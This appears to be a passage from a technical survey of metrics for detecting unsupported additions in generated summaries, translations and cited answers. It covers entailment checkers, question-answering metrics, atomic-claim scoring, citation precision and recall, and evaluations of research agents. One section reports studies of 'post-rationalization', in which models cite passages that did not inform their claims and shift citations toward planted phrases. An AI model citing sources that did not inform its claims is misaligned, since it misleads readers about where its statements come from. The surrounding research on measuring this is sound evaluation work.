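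Using larger passages helped a little in the *SummaC* experiments, where pairing neighbouring source sentences raised balanced accuracy from 74.4% to 74.7%. Pairing doesn't help when the relevant facts are several paragraphs apart. Kryściński and colleagues had argued for using the whole article for this reason, but a model trained on short premises may not work well on a full article. In pilot tests, Laban and colleagues found that NLI models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

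Oukelmoun and colleagues deal with this by splitting the source separately into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts and checking each claim against every resulting passage, up to 31 in total. But each extra passage adds another chance of a false match. If an unrelated passage has a 1% chance of appearing to support an addition, and these chances are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one of 31 passages will. Because the method takes the maximum score, a single false match can decide the result. The best *SummaC* metric is less vulnerable to this because it uses the whole distribution of scores.

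Long sources remain harder for current systems. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for sources under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more, but the two groups contain different mixes of datasets, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

### Shared words, numbers and negation

In the study by Falke and colleagues, one source article reported that a house built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection a day after his death. A summarizer wrote that the house was *built* for inspection a day after his death. People spot the error at once, but nearly every word in the false sentence also appears in the source, and all five NLI models gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%.

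Falke and colleagues connect this to a shortcut McCoy and colleagues described in 2019, in which NLI models treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Later models still have this problem. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) links many missed errors to high word overlap and warns that a small change such as a negation can go undetected. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that hallucinations on the source's topic can also mislead NLI checkers.

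Additions bring in new words, so they should be easier to catch than false claims made by recombining the source's own words. But a short addition to a copied sentence can be missed. In "The clinic opened in May, ahead of schedule", the first five words come from the source and only the last three are unsupported.

GauntletScore includes a fixed rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, but it made practically no difference overall on the benchmark. The rule wrongly rejected 107 supported claims, about 0.5% of all supported claims, and caught 29 unsupported ones, about 0.4% of all unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson do not explain the false alarms, but a strict comparison would wrongly reject claims with rounded numbers, converted units or totals that the summarizer correctly added up.

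### Pronouns and missing context

The sentence "It has twelve beds" doesn't show what "it" refers to. If the source describes both a clinic and a hospital, a checker given only this sentence may find support for it in the passage about the wrong building. Splitting the source into passages causes the same problem, because a passage may begin with "it" or "she" when the name is in the previous one. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that pronouns are the main bottleneck in their system and lead to false contradictions.

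Rewriting each sentence so that it stands alone did not improve accuracy when *MiniCheck* tested it with GPT-4 as the rewriter. Rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of claims, depending on the dataset, but GPT-4's accuracy as a checker stayed the same and that of the largest *MiniCheck* model fell by 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that checkers can often infer what a pronoun refers to, especially when the claim and document share a subject, but they expect rewriting to matter when a system has to search for the right document first.

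### Inferences that readers accept

Benchmarks differ in whether they allow borderline inferences such as "The clinic is staffed around the clock". *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) uses a strict standard, under which a summary that calls Peveril Point a cliff is inconsistent if the article never says it is one, even if Peveril Point is a cliff.

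A checker that is stricter than the annotators will report too many additions. On WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims and the pages they cite, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims, while one of its decision models accepted 88% when used alone. In a sample of its errors, the system had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or rejected claims over a trivial missing detail. AI agents classified these errors without human review. A lenient checker would accept the paraphrases, but it would probably also accept more plausible inventions, because a model that estimates support scores them much like reasonable inferences.

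### Choosing a threshold

Each of these checkers produces a score, and a sentence counts as unsupported if its score falls below a chosen threshold. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using its own labelled examples. *MiniCheck* used 0.5 for every dataset, on the grounds that a checker should work on a new task without labelled data. The 74.4% for *SummaC* in 2021 and the 67.9% in the later comparison therefore come from different thresholding procedures, as well as different versions of the metric and different texts.

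The choice of threshold often makes little difference, because many checkers give values close to 0 or 1. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that tuning the threshold improves results slightly, with little benefit for frontier models. The threshold matters more when errors are rare. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in *Grounding Probes* had an F1 score of 0.76 overall, but only about 0.40 for two generators that hallucinated in about 10% of their responses.

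False alarms also distort the rate of unsupported additions that a checker reports. Suppose a checker has GauntletScore's average rates, rejecting 18% of supported claims and catching 77% of unsupported ones. If 5% of a model's claims are unsupported, the checker will flag about 21% of all claims. If the true rate doubles to 10%, it will flag about 24%. The reported rate is far too high in both cases, and it rises by only about three percentage points when the true rate doubles.

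Public hallucination rates have the same weakness. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has run a leaderboard since 2023 using its own trained checker, HHEM. Hobbs and Hinson cite its October 2026 table, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. Some of those hallucinations are presumably false alarms, and models that paraphrase more freely may trigger more of them. Vectara's own researchers describe limitations in current detectors as a reason for developing a new approach in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues). Their newer judge, FaithJudge, described briefly in *GSAR* (2026), is a language model that is given human-labelled examples of hallucinations before judging.

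## Question-answering-based metrics

Question-answering metrics generate questions from the output and look for the answers in the source. If a summary claims, without support from the source, that the clinic "has shortened waiting times in the district", one question is "What has the clinic shortened?" The source doesn't answer it, so the summary's score goes down.

### From phrases to a score

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, describe the steps that these metrics share:

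1. Select phrases a₁, …, aₙ from the summary, usually names and other noun phrases.
2. For each phrase aᵢ, generate a question qᵢ that it answers, using the summary as context.
3. Discard the question if a question-answering model cannot recover the phrase from the summary.
4. Answer the remaining questions from the source, D.
5. Compare each answer A(qᵢ, D) with the original phrase and average the results:

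score = (1/n) Σ sim(A(qᵢ, D), aᵢ).

Here sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. For the summary "The clinic opened in May. It has shortened waiting times in the district", an ideal system would produce this:

| Phrase | Question | Answer from the source | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | What opened in May? | The clinic | 1 |
| May | When did the clinic open? | May | 1 |
| waiting times | What has the clinic shortened? | None | 0 |
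| the district | Where has the clinic shortened waiting times? | None | 0 |

The score is 0.5, and the failed questions seem to tell a reader exactly which claim to distrust.

### Where the questions come from

A question-answering metric can test for additions with questions drawn from the summary. To test for omissions, it can draw questions from the source and check whether the summary still contains the answers. No question drawn from the clinic text would mention waiting times, so a metric that uses only source questions gives the same score whether or not the summary includes the sentence about them.

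*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) combines the two directions. Precision (P) is the average answer similarity for questions drawn from the summary. Recall (R) is the share of source questions that the summary can answer, with more weight on those that human summaries tend to answer. The final score is the F1 of the two, 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose every step works, all questions have equal weight, and the clinic text yields five questions, about the clinic, May, the beds, the nurses and the night:

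| Summary | Precision | Recall | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and beds | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Opening, beds and nurses | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opening, beds, nurses and invented waiting times | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.83 |

If training moves a generator from the first summary to the third, the combined score rises from 0.75 to 0.83, while precision alone falls because the generator has started to invent things.

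Recall can even reward an error. Scialom and colleagues count a source question as answered if the summary contains any answer to it, to avoid penalizing different wordings of the right answer. A summary that wrongly says the clinic has two beds therefore gets full credit for the question about beds.

Their results support scoring precision and recall separately. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, precision had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.42 for the combined score and 0.31 for recall. On summaries of BBC articles, the correlations were 0.33, 0.29 and 0.14 respectively. The combined score was better for relevance, which supports using it to measure overall quality but not to count additions.

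### Four versions of the pipeline

QuestEval followed two metrics that draw questions only from the summary: *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) and QAGS, from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020). *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) then tested many combinations of components and kept the best one.

| Metric | Phrases | Question generator | Where it looks for answers | Comparison |
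|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | Noun phrases and names | Trained to turn statements into questions | Source | Word overlap |
| QAGS | Noun phrases and names | Trained on questions people wrote about news; keeps the 20 most probable | Source and summary | Word overlap |
| QuestEval | Nouns and names | Trained on questions people wrote about news and Wikipedia | Source for summary questions, summary for source questions | Word overlap for precision, presence of an answer for recall |
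| QAFactEval | Noun phrases | Trained to turn statements into questions | Source | Learned similarity score, or 0 if there is no answer |

Word overlap here is also an F1 score, calculated from the words that the two answers share.

All four did better than earlier metrics on news summaries, but their performance depended heavily on the data. QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments on CNN and Daily Mail summaries but only 0.17 on BBC summaries, even though Wang and colleagues had put each journalist's introductory sentence back into the BBC articles. This made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that facts found only in that sentence no longer counted as unsupported additions.

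### Which component matters most

Fabbri and colleagues changed one component of QAFactEval at a time and measured balanced accuracy on validation data from the *SummaC* benchmark. The full metric scored 77.5%.

| Change | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Select only names, not all noun phrases | 66.4% |
| Use QuestEval's question generator | 67.0% |
| Neither discard bad questions nor give unanswerable ones a zero | 67.4% |
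| Require answers to match exactly | 68.4% |
| Compare answers by word overlap | 71.7% |
| Use the weakest answering model tested | 75.7% |

Selecting only names hurt performance the most, probably because a summary contained only about three names but more than ten noun phrases. The choice of question generator mattered almost as much. The best one produced clumsy questions that took most of their words from the summary and averaged about 17 tokens, compared with about 10 for the others. The extra context apparently made the right answer easier to find.

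The choice of answering model made little difference. The QAGS experiments had a similar result. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the metric correlated slightly less with human judgments when it used the strongest of three answering models than when it used the weakest. Better reading comprehension alone is therefore unlikely to fix these metrics, although recognizing that a question has no answer is a separate and important skill.

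On the benchmark's test data, QAFactEval averaged 77.8% and QuestEval 68.2%. Like the entailment-based metrics, both scored below their averages on the BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues, which contain many additions. QAFactEval scored only 63.1% on these summaries and QuestEval 61.9%.

### Additions that no question tests

A metric that selects only noun phrases can miss additions elsewhere in a sentence. For example, "Two nurses work at night because the clinic has twelve beds" adds a cause that the source doesn't give. But its noun phrases are all in the source, and short questions such as "Who works at night?" and "How many beds does the clinic have?" get matching answers. The metric can miss an added evaluation in the same way. If the summary says the clinic "opened successfully in May", the question "When did the clinic open?" doesn't test "successfully", the only unsupported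 word.

Kamoi and colleagues measured this gap using summaries in which annotators had marked each unsupported word. About 26% of those words, mostly prepositions and verbs, were outside names and noun phrases. They also found that QAFactEval discards about 30% of the noun phrases it selects because their questions fail the check in step 3. QuestEval loses fewer than 5% because it writes several questions per phrase. If supported and unsupported phrases are equally likely to be discarded, QAFactEval directly tests only about half of the unsupported words (0.74 × 0.70 ≈ 0.52).

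Some of the other half still affect the score, because they end up in questions about neighbouring phrases. But this causes a different problem.

### False premises in the questions

Suppose the source says that a clinic opened in May, and the summary says, "The clinic, which has shortened waiting times, opened in May." A long question about the date would be "When did the clinic, which has shortened waiting times, open?" An answering model that takes the premise into account may find no answer, because the source doesn't mention shorter waiting times. The metric then marks "May" as unsupported, though it is correct. A model that ignores the premise answers "May", and the invented clause doesn't lower this part of the score.

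Questions that repeat a summary's unsupported additions are common. In one set of unfaithful BBC summaries, Kamoi and colleagues found that 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained at least one word that annotators had marked as coming from outside the source, compared with 45% for QuestEval, whose questions are shorter. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval correctly accepted 93% of supported phrases when the question contained no error from the summary, but only 65% when it contained an outside addition.

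These mistakes have little effect on the verdict for a whole summary, because a summary that produces false premises is already unfaithful, but they make the error hard to locate. The score also doesn't reliably show how many additions a summary contains, because one addition can cause a single question or nearly all of them to fail, depending on how the sentence is written.

A trivial method turned out to be better at finding the errors. It marks a noun, number, adjective or pronoun as unsupported if the word doesn't appear in the source. The table gives F1 scores for identifying unsupported phrases, counting only phrases that both question-answering metrics had actually tested:

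| Method | BBC, first dataset | CNN and Daily Mail | BBC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up words in the source | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

On the first BBC dataset, both question-answering metrics had judged whole summaries more accurately than word lookup. Good accuracy on whole summaries is therefore no evidence that the failed questions identify the right words, which undermines the main reason to prefer these metrics.

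The researchers replaced QAFactEval's automatic questions with 2,186 of their own, written at different lengths for 150 summaries. Short, medium and long questions all located errors only about as well as the automatic ones. Long questions carried over more false premises, and short ones were often ambiguous. For example, if a summary mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, "Where was there heavy rain?" may get the answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire" from a source that names all three counties. Choosing the best question for each phrase in hindsight did help, but a metric cannot do that without already knowing which phrases are wrong.

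Kamoi and colleagues concluded that developers should favour entailment-based metrics. They argue that a question containing nearly the whole sentence is already a weak entailment test, with an extra answer-matching step that can go wrong. That seems right for finding unsupported content, although Fabbri and colleagues had found that combining question-answering-based and entailment-based metrics raised benchmark accuracy from 77.8% to 79.5%.

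### Guesses and paraphrases

A wrong guess by the answering model is often harmless. If it answers "What has the clinic shortened?" with "twelve beds", the similarity to "waiting times" is still zero. But a model that always gives an answer can let an invented claim such as "Two nurses own the clinic" pass. Asked who owns the clinic, it may well pick "two nurses", the only people in the source, and that answer matches the claim. QAFactEval protects against this by scoring unanswerable questions as zero. Without that rule, the metric's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 72.1%.

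*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that newer models still guess answers. It gave 39 models the same questions, both with texts that contained enough information to answer them and with texts that didn't. Most models were strongly biased toward answering, and most of their faithfulness errors were made-up answers when the text was insufficient.

Comparing answers by word overlap causes errors in the other direction. If the summary says "a dozen" and the source says "twelve", the overlap is zero. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's question-answer pairs by hand. About 94% of the questions were mostly grammatical and correct, but the answering model behaved correctly on only 78%. Most of its errors came from failing to recognize an unanswerable question or to find an answer that existed (14%). Correct answers also scored lower when their wording differed, as with "Donald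 Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" (16%).

Because the steps depend on each other, small error rates compound. If four steps each work 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four work for only about 81% of phrases.

### Versions built on large language models

Large language models can do every step from a prompt, and they are not limited to noun phrases. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) had GPT-3.5 write yes-or-no questions about a summary and answer them from both texts. If the answer to "Has the clinic shortened waiting times?" is "yes" based on the summary but "unknown" based on the source, the method counts it as a hallucination. If the answer is "yes" based on one text and "no" based on the other, the method counts it as an inconsistency.

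Yes-or-no questions can test causes and evaluations, and their answers can be compared without matching paraphrases. But the method still needs good questions, and the model tended to write only ones with the answer "yes". A question that neither text answers also counts in the summary's favour. A yes-or-no question hardly differs from the claim it tests, and Gilhuly and Shahzad themselves say that splitting a summary into facts and checking each against the source addresses consistency more directly.

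In translation, the newer metrics mostly draw their questions from the source, which should make them poor at detecting additions, but the results for *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) partly contradict this. *AskQE* generates questions from an English source sentence and answers them from both that sentence and an automatic back-translation of the output. Expanding a phrase with new meaning lowered the scores, but the metric had difficulty detecting added details that the context already implied.

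This is probably because the researchers expanded phrases that were already in the sentence, and such a phrase can be the answer to a source question. If the answer to "When did the clinic open?" changes from "May" to "May, ahead of schedule", the word overlap falls from 1 to 0.4. A separate sentence about waiting times would leave the answer unchanged. Source questions can therefore detect additions to their answers, but not additions made as separate statements.

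AskQE competes with other quality-estimation metrics. In a simulation on medical translations, its decisions to accept or reject a translation agreed with those based on professional annotations 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best alternative. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results for TREQA, its metric for whole paragraphs. When choosing the better of two literary translations without a reference translation, the best version of TREQA agreed with experts 57.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for xCOMET. On a second set of novels, prompting Claude Sonnet 3.5 to list translation errors worked better than TREQA in all three language pairs.

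Fernandes and colleagues also found familiar failures, including questions that repeated errors from the translation and answers that the text did not support. When the question-writing model saw the candidate translations, it often copied its "correct" answers from whichever translation came first, so the researchers had to regenerate the answers from the source or reference.

The older metrics QAGS and QuestEval also remain in use, for example to evaluate *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarization system for less-resourced languages. But no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare, on the same summaries, a question-answering metric built on a current model with the same model checking claims directly. The strongest checkers on LLM-AggreFact judge claims without generating questions. Until someone runs that comparison, direct checking looks like the better default for detecting additions, since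 it avoids most of the steps at which question-answering metrics fail.

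## Attribution metrics: claims, citations and evidence

A checker that judges claims directly needs a rule for what counts as support. The standard rule comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement is *attributable to identified sources* (AIS) if an ordinary reader would agree that it holds according to the source. This tests whether the statement is faithful to the source, not whether it is factually correct. For example, "According to the clinic text, the clinic has more beds than night nurses" passes, while "According to the clinic text, the clinic has shortened waiting times" fails.

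Annotators first have to work out what a statement means in context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers, "He was 25 years old," annotators judge the claim that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. A source that gives his birth date and the album's release date supports this claim, although the annotator has to calculate his age.

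The rule doesn't settle borderline cases. In another of the paper's examples, the source gives the running times of three films, and the statement gives the total for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. Checking the statement takes simple addition, but the reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. The definition requires agreement "with a chosen level of confidence", so whoever writes the guidelines decides how strict to be.

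### Scoring atomic claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split machine-written biographies into *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences are often too coarse to judge: ChatGPT's averaged 4.4 claims, and about 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. The score is

FActScore = supported claims / all claims,

averaged over the prompts that the model answers.

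Annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. The best automatic versions of this check came within two points of the human scores, but such close averages can hide mistakes that cancel out. When ChatGPT was the checker, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

FActScore can check claims against any collection of texts. If the collection contains only the clinic text, the claim about waiting times lowers the score. The published scores use Wikipedia, so they measure factuality against Wikipedia rather than faithfulness to a user-supplied source.

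Two later metrics check claims against the web. In SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), a language model splits the response into claims, rewrites vague references and drops claims it considers irrelevant, then looks for evidence with Google Search. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses Google Search but extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

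SAFE and VeriScore both report a measure called F1@K, which also rewards an answer for containing enough facts. With S supported claims out of n, and K as the number expected for that kind of task,

- precision P = S / n,
- recall R = min(S / K, 1),
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose K is 4, a local newspaper has reported that waiting times fell, and the web also confirms the clinic's opening date and number of beds:

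| Summary | Checked against | P | R | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and beds | Clinic text or web | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.67 |
| Opening, beds and waiting times | Clinic text | 2/3 | 2/4 | 0.57 |
| Opening, beds and waiting times | Web | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.86 |

A true addition lowers the score under a source check but raises it under a web check, so a web check can't flag it as an addition.

A web check can also reject faithful claims. If the source is a private staff rota, no search will confirm that two nurses work at night. Searches can be inconclusive on public topics too. Annotators who compared 320 claims from model responses with search results found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the rest. One claim that VeriScore marked as unsupported was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. Song and colleagues searched extensively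 and found no evidence either way.

F1@K also favours longer answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged about 16 sentences per response and scored 56.0, while a later version averaged fewer than 9 and scored 43.5. The researchers attribute the lower score to the shorter responses.

### How splitting changes the score

The same summary can get different scores depending on how finely the splitter divides it into claims. "The clinic opened in May and has twelve beds. It has shortened waiting times in the district" contains three claims if the splitter separates only the main statements. The source supports the two in the first sentence but not the one in the second, so the score is 0.67. A finer splitter might turn the first sentence into five claims (there is a clinic, it opened, it opened in May, it has beds, it has twelve beds), which raises the score to 5/6, or 0.83. If it also splits the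 unsupported sentence into four claims, the score falls to 5/9, or 0.56.

Real splitters differ by similar amounts. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites averages that range from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography across methods. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the choice of method also affects the measured level of support. Scores before and after training are therefore comparable only if the splitter stays the same. Even then, a change in the generator's style could change how finely the splitter divides the text.

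Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove its unsupported part. "Two nurses work at night because the clinic has twelve beds" might become one claim about nurses and one about beds. The source supports both, but the invented causal link is no longer checked. Song and colleagues give a real example, in which a model wrote that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't show that the first solidified the second. Keeping the sentence whole preserves the connection but makes the sentence harder to verify.

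Splitting can also leave pronouns unresolved, as in FActScore's claim "His notable film credits include *The Game*". A splitter can also create a claim that isn't in the output, for instance by turning "may have shortened waiting times" into "shortened waiting times". The checker would then count the splitter's mistake as the generator's.

Some claim splitters produce trivial or redundant claims. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text and four overlapping claims about Longwood House from another, starting with the claim that it is a place. When such claims are supported, they reduce the effect of an unsupported addition on the score, which is a bigger problem when the score is used as a reward. Annotators preferred VeriScore's claim lists to those from SAFE's extraction method in 93% of judgments, but they were choosing the list with the most verifiable content and did not test whether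 it preserved every addition.

### Citation recall and precision

The 2023 study of generative search engines relied on annotators to measure citation recall and precision. The ALCE benchmark, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, computes its own versions of both automatically with an entailment model. Let C be the passages that sentence s cites. Then

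- recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and the passages in C together entail s, and 0 otherwise.
- precision(c) = 1 for a citation c if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

In ALCE, a citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence on its own and the other citations support the sentence without it. ALCE averages recall over sentences and precision over citations.

Suppose the three sentences of the clinic text are passages [1], [2] and [3], and the checker understands that "it" means the clinic:

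| Output sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in May. | [1] | 1 | 1 |
| It has more beds than night nurses. | [1], [2], [3] | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| It has shortened waiting times. | [2] | 0 | 0 |
| Patients now wait less than an hour. | None | 0 | None |

Recall is 2/4, or 0.50, and precision is 3/5, or 0.60. If the generator removes the citation from the third sentence, recall stays the same but precision rises to 3/4, or 0.75. Precision therefore can't detect uncited additions, and a generator can raise its precision by leaving additions uncited.

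Low recall doesn't prove that a response contains additions either. "The clinic opened in May [3]" scores 0 if passage [3] doesn't support it, even though passage [1] does. To count additions, a metric has to compare each sentence with the whole source as well as with the cited passages.

Recall can also miss additions if it leaves out sentences that seem not to need a citation. ALCE gives every uncited sentence a 0, which penalizes harmless ones such as "I'm happy to help." *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instead uses a language model to decide whether each sentence needs a citation and discards those that don't. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives an uncited sentence a recall of 0 only if a judge decides that it needs a citation. The judge's instructions exempt transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims already cited. These exemptions are sensible, but a closing line such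 as "Overall, the clinic has made care easier to reach" looks like a summary even though it adds a claim.

Some precision measures accept a page that is only on the right subject. *DEEPRUBRIC* counts a cited snippet as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement, so a snippet that gives only the opening date would count for "The clinic opened in May and has shortened waiting times." *ProvenAI* (2026) compares the titles of cited documents with those of the expected ones, and its looser setting requires the titles to share only 34% of their distinct words. "Northside Clinic opening" and "Northside Clinic staffing" share two of their four distinct words, or 50%, so they would match. These measures can help judge whether a system found useful documents, but they don't establish that a document supports the whole claim.

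### Whether the model used the source

A cited passage can support a claim without having influenced it. For example, a model can use what it learned in training to write that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a passage that confirms it. The claim is not an unsupported addition, because the reader still gets valid evidence. But a model that adds citations after writing may attach the closest passage when none supports the claim.

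ALCE includes a test of this approach, in which ChatGPT answered questions without seeing any passages and a search system then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model saw five passages before writing. Its responses contained almost as many of the expected short answers, 38.3% compared with 40.4%. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) also compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, and found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness. In both approaches, citation quality depended mainly on how well the system retrieved documents.

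Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure influence by removing parts of the source:

1. Split the source into sentences and delete a random selection of them.
2. Compute p, the probability that the model would write the same statement given the remaining text.
3. Repeat this with other random selections. The researchers often used only 32.
4. Fit a formula that predicts p from which sentences were present:

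log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d.

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's influence. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero because usually only a few sentences account for a statement.

Suppose "The clinic opened in May" has a probability of 0.90 when the first source sentence is present and 0.05 when it is absent. The left side of the formula falls from 2.2 to −2.9, so that source sentence has a weight of about 5.1. If the probability of the waiting-times claim falls only from 0.10 to 0.09, the weight is about 0.1, which suggests that the claim came from somewhere else.

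Influence and support can occur in any combination:

| | The source influenced the claim | The source had little influence |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports the claim** | The model reported the source | The model knew the fact already |
| **The source does not support the claim** | The model misread the source or elaborated on it | The model added the claim from memory |

Influence alone therefore can't identify additions, which is also the weakness of the source-contribution measures used in translation.

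The two kinds of check can be combined. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether they confirmed it. The model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better this way than when it checked them against the whole context. The experiment measured whether answers were correct, not whether the source supported them, but a reviewer could use the same procedure to find the passage the model had misread.

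*ProvenAI* uses a simpler test, removing one document at a time to see whether the answer or its citations change. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, so both will seem unused. *ContextCite* is less likely to make this mistake because its random deletions sometimes remove both. However, it needs the model's probabilities and dozens of extra computations for each response, which would take a lot of compute over a training run.

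### Citations that move

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define *post-rationalization* as a model answering without regard to the documents and then looking for one to cite. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to write cited answers. After the model had answered a question from five passages, they copied a short phrase from a cited statement into another passage and asked again. The phrase was usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and gave the model no reason to cite the passage it was added to.

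Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The 57% figure is the rate at which citations followed a planted phrase in one condition. It doesn't measure what share of ordinary citations are post-rationalized, although the abstract describes it as "up to 57% of the citations".

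Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added a control it had lacked, the same passages without the planted words. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another claim. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cited 79% to 90% of these somewhere in its new answer, but because it had cited all of them before, that rate alone does not show that the planted words prompted the citations.

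For the main measure, the researchers added text to passages the model had not cited, and counted only cases where the model then cited the altered passage for the same claim. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Citations switched in this way for 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of claims on four datasets.

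Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. None improved detectably. Two showed no significant change, and the third was 3.0 points worse on one dataset. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 points but could have missed smaller ones. The agents also worked in an unfamiliar format, because they received fixed passages instead of searching.

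This result is compatible with the rise in fabrication that Chen and colleagues found in their medical agent, because the planted-phrase test measures whether citations move, not how much unsupported content the agent writes. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the result's meaning is also debatable, because once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

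### Search assistants and research agents

Research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search and research services on 303 questions, with results as of August 2025. For each answer, GPT-5 judged which statements were relevant to the question and which listed sources supported each statement. A relevant statement counted as unsupported if none of the listed sources supported it, whether or not it had a citation. *Citation accuracy* was the share of citations whose source supported the statement they were attached to.

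| System | Unsupported relevant statements | Citation accuracy | Citations per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 1.4 |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 0.4 |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 0.3 |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 0.2 |

YouChat's citations were nearly as accurate as those of GPT-5 deep research, but its rate of unsupported statements was six times as high. A buyer who compared only citation accuracy would have missed almost all of that difference. (The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in the text.)

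The exact rates may be unreliable. GPT-5's judgments of support correlated with human judgments at only 0.62 on a sample of 100. About 15% of web pages failed to load, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would have counted as unsupported. The Perplexity figures are also hard to reconcile. An average answer had about 30 statements and six citations, of which three or four were accurate. Yet only about seven statements were relevant, and if 2.5% of those were supported, the average answer had far less than one supported relevant statement. Most of the accurate citations must have belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, unless answers differed greatly from the averages.

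Other evaluations report higher citation accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. That benchmark checks whether a cited page supports the claim attached to it, so these scores don't cover claims without citations. On DRACO, which uses 100 tasks drawn from real Perplexity use, the best system reached 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tasks and scoring rules differ too much for these numbers to show a trend.

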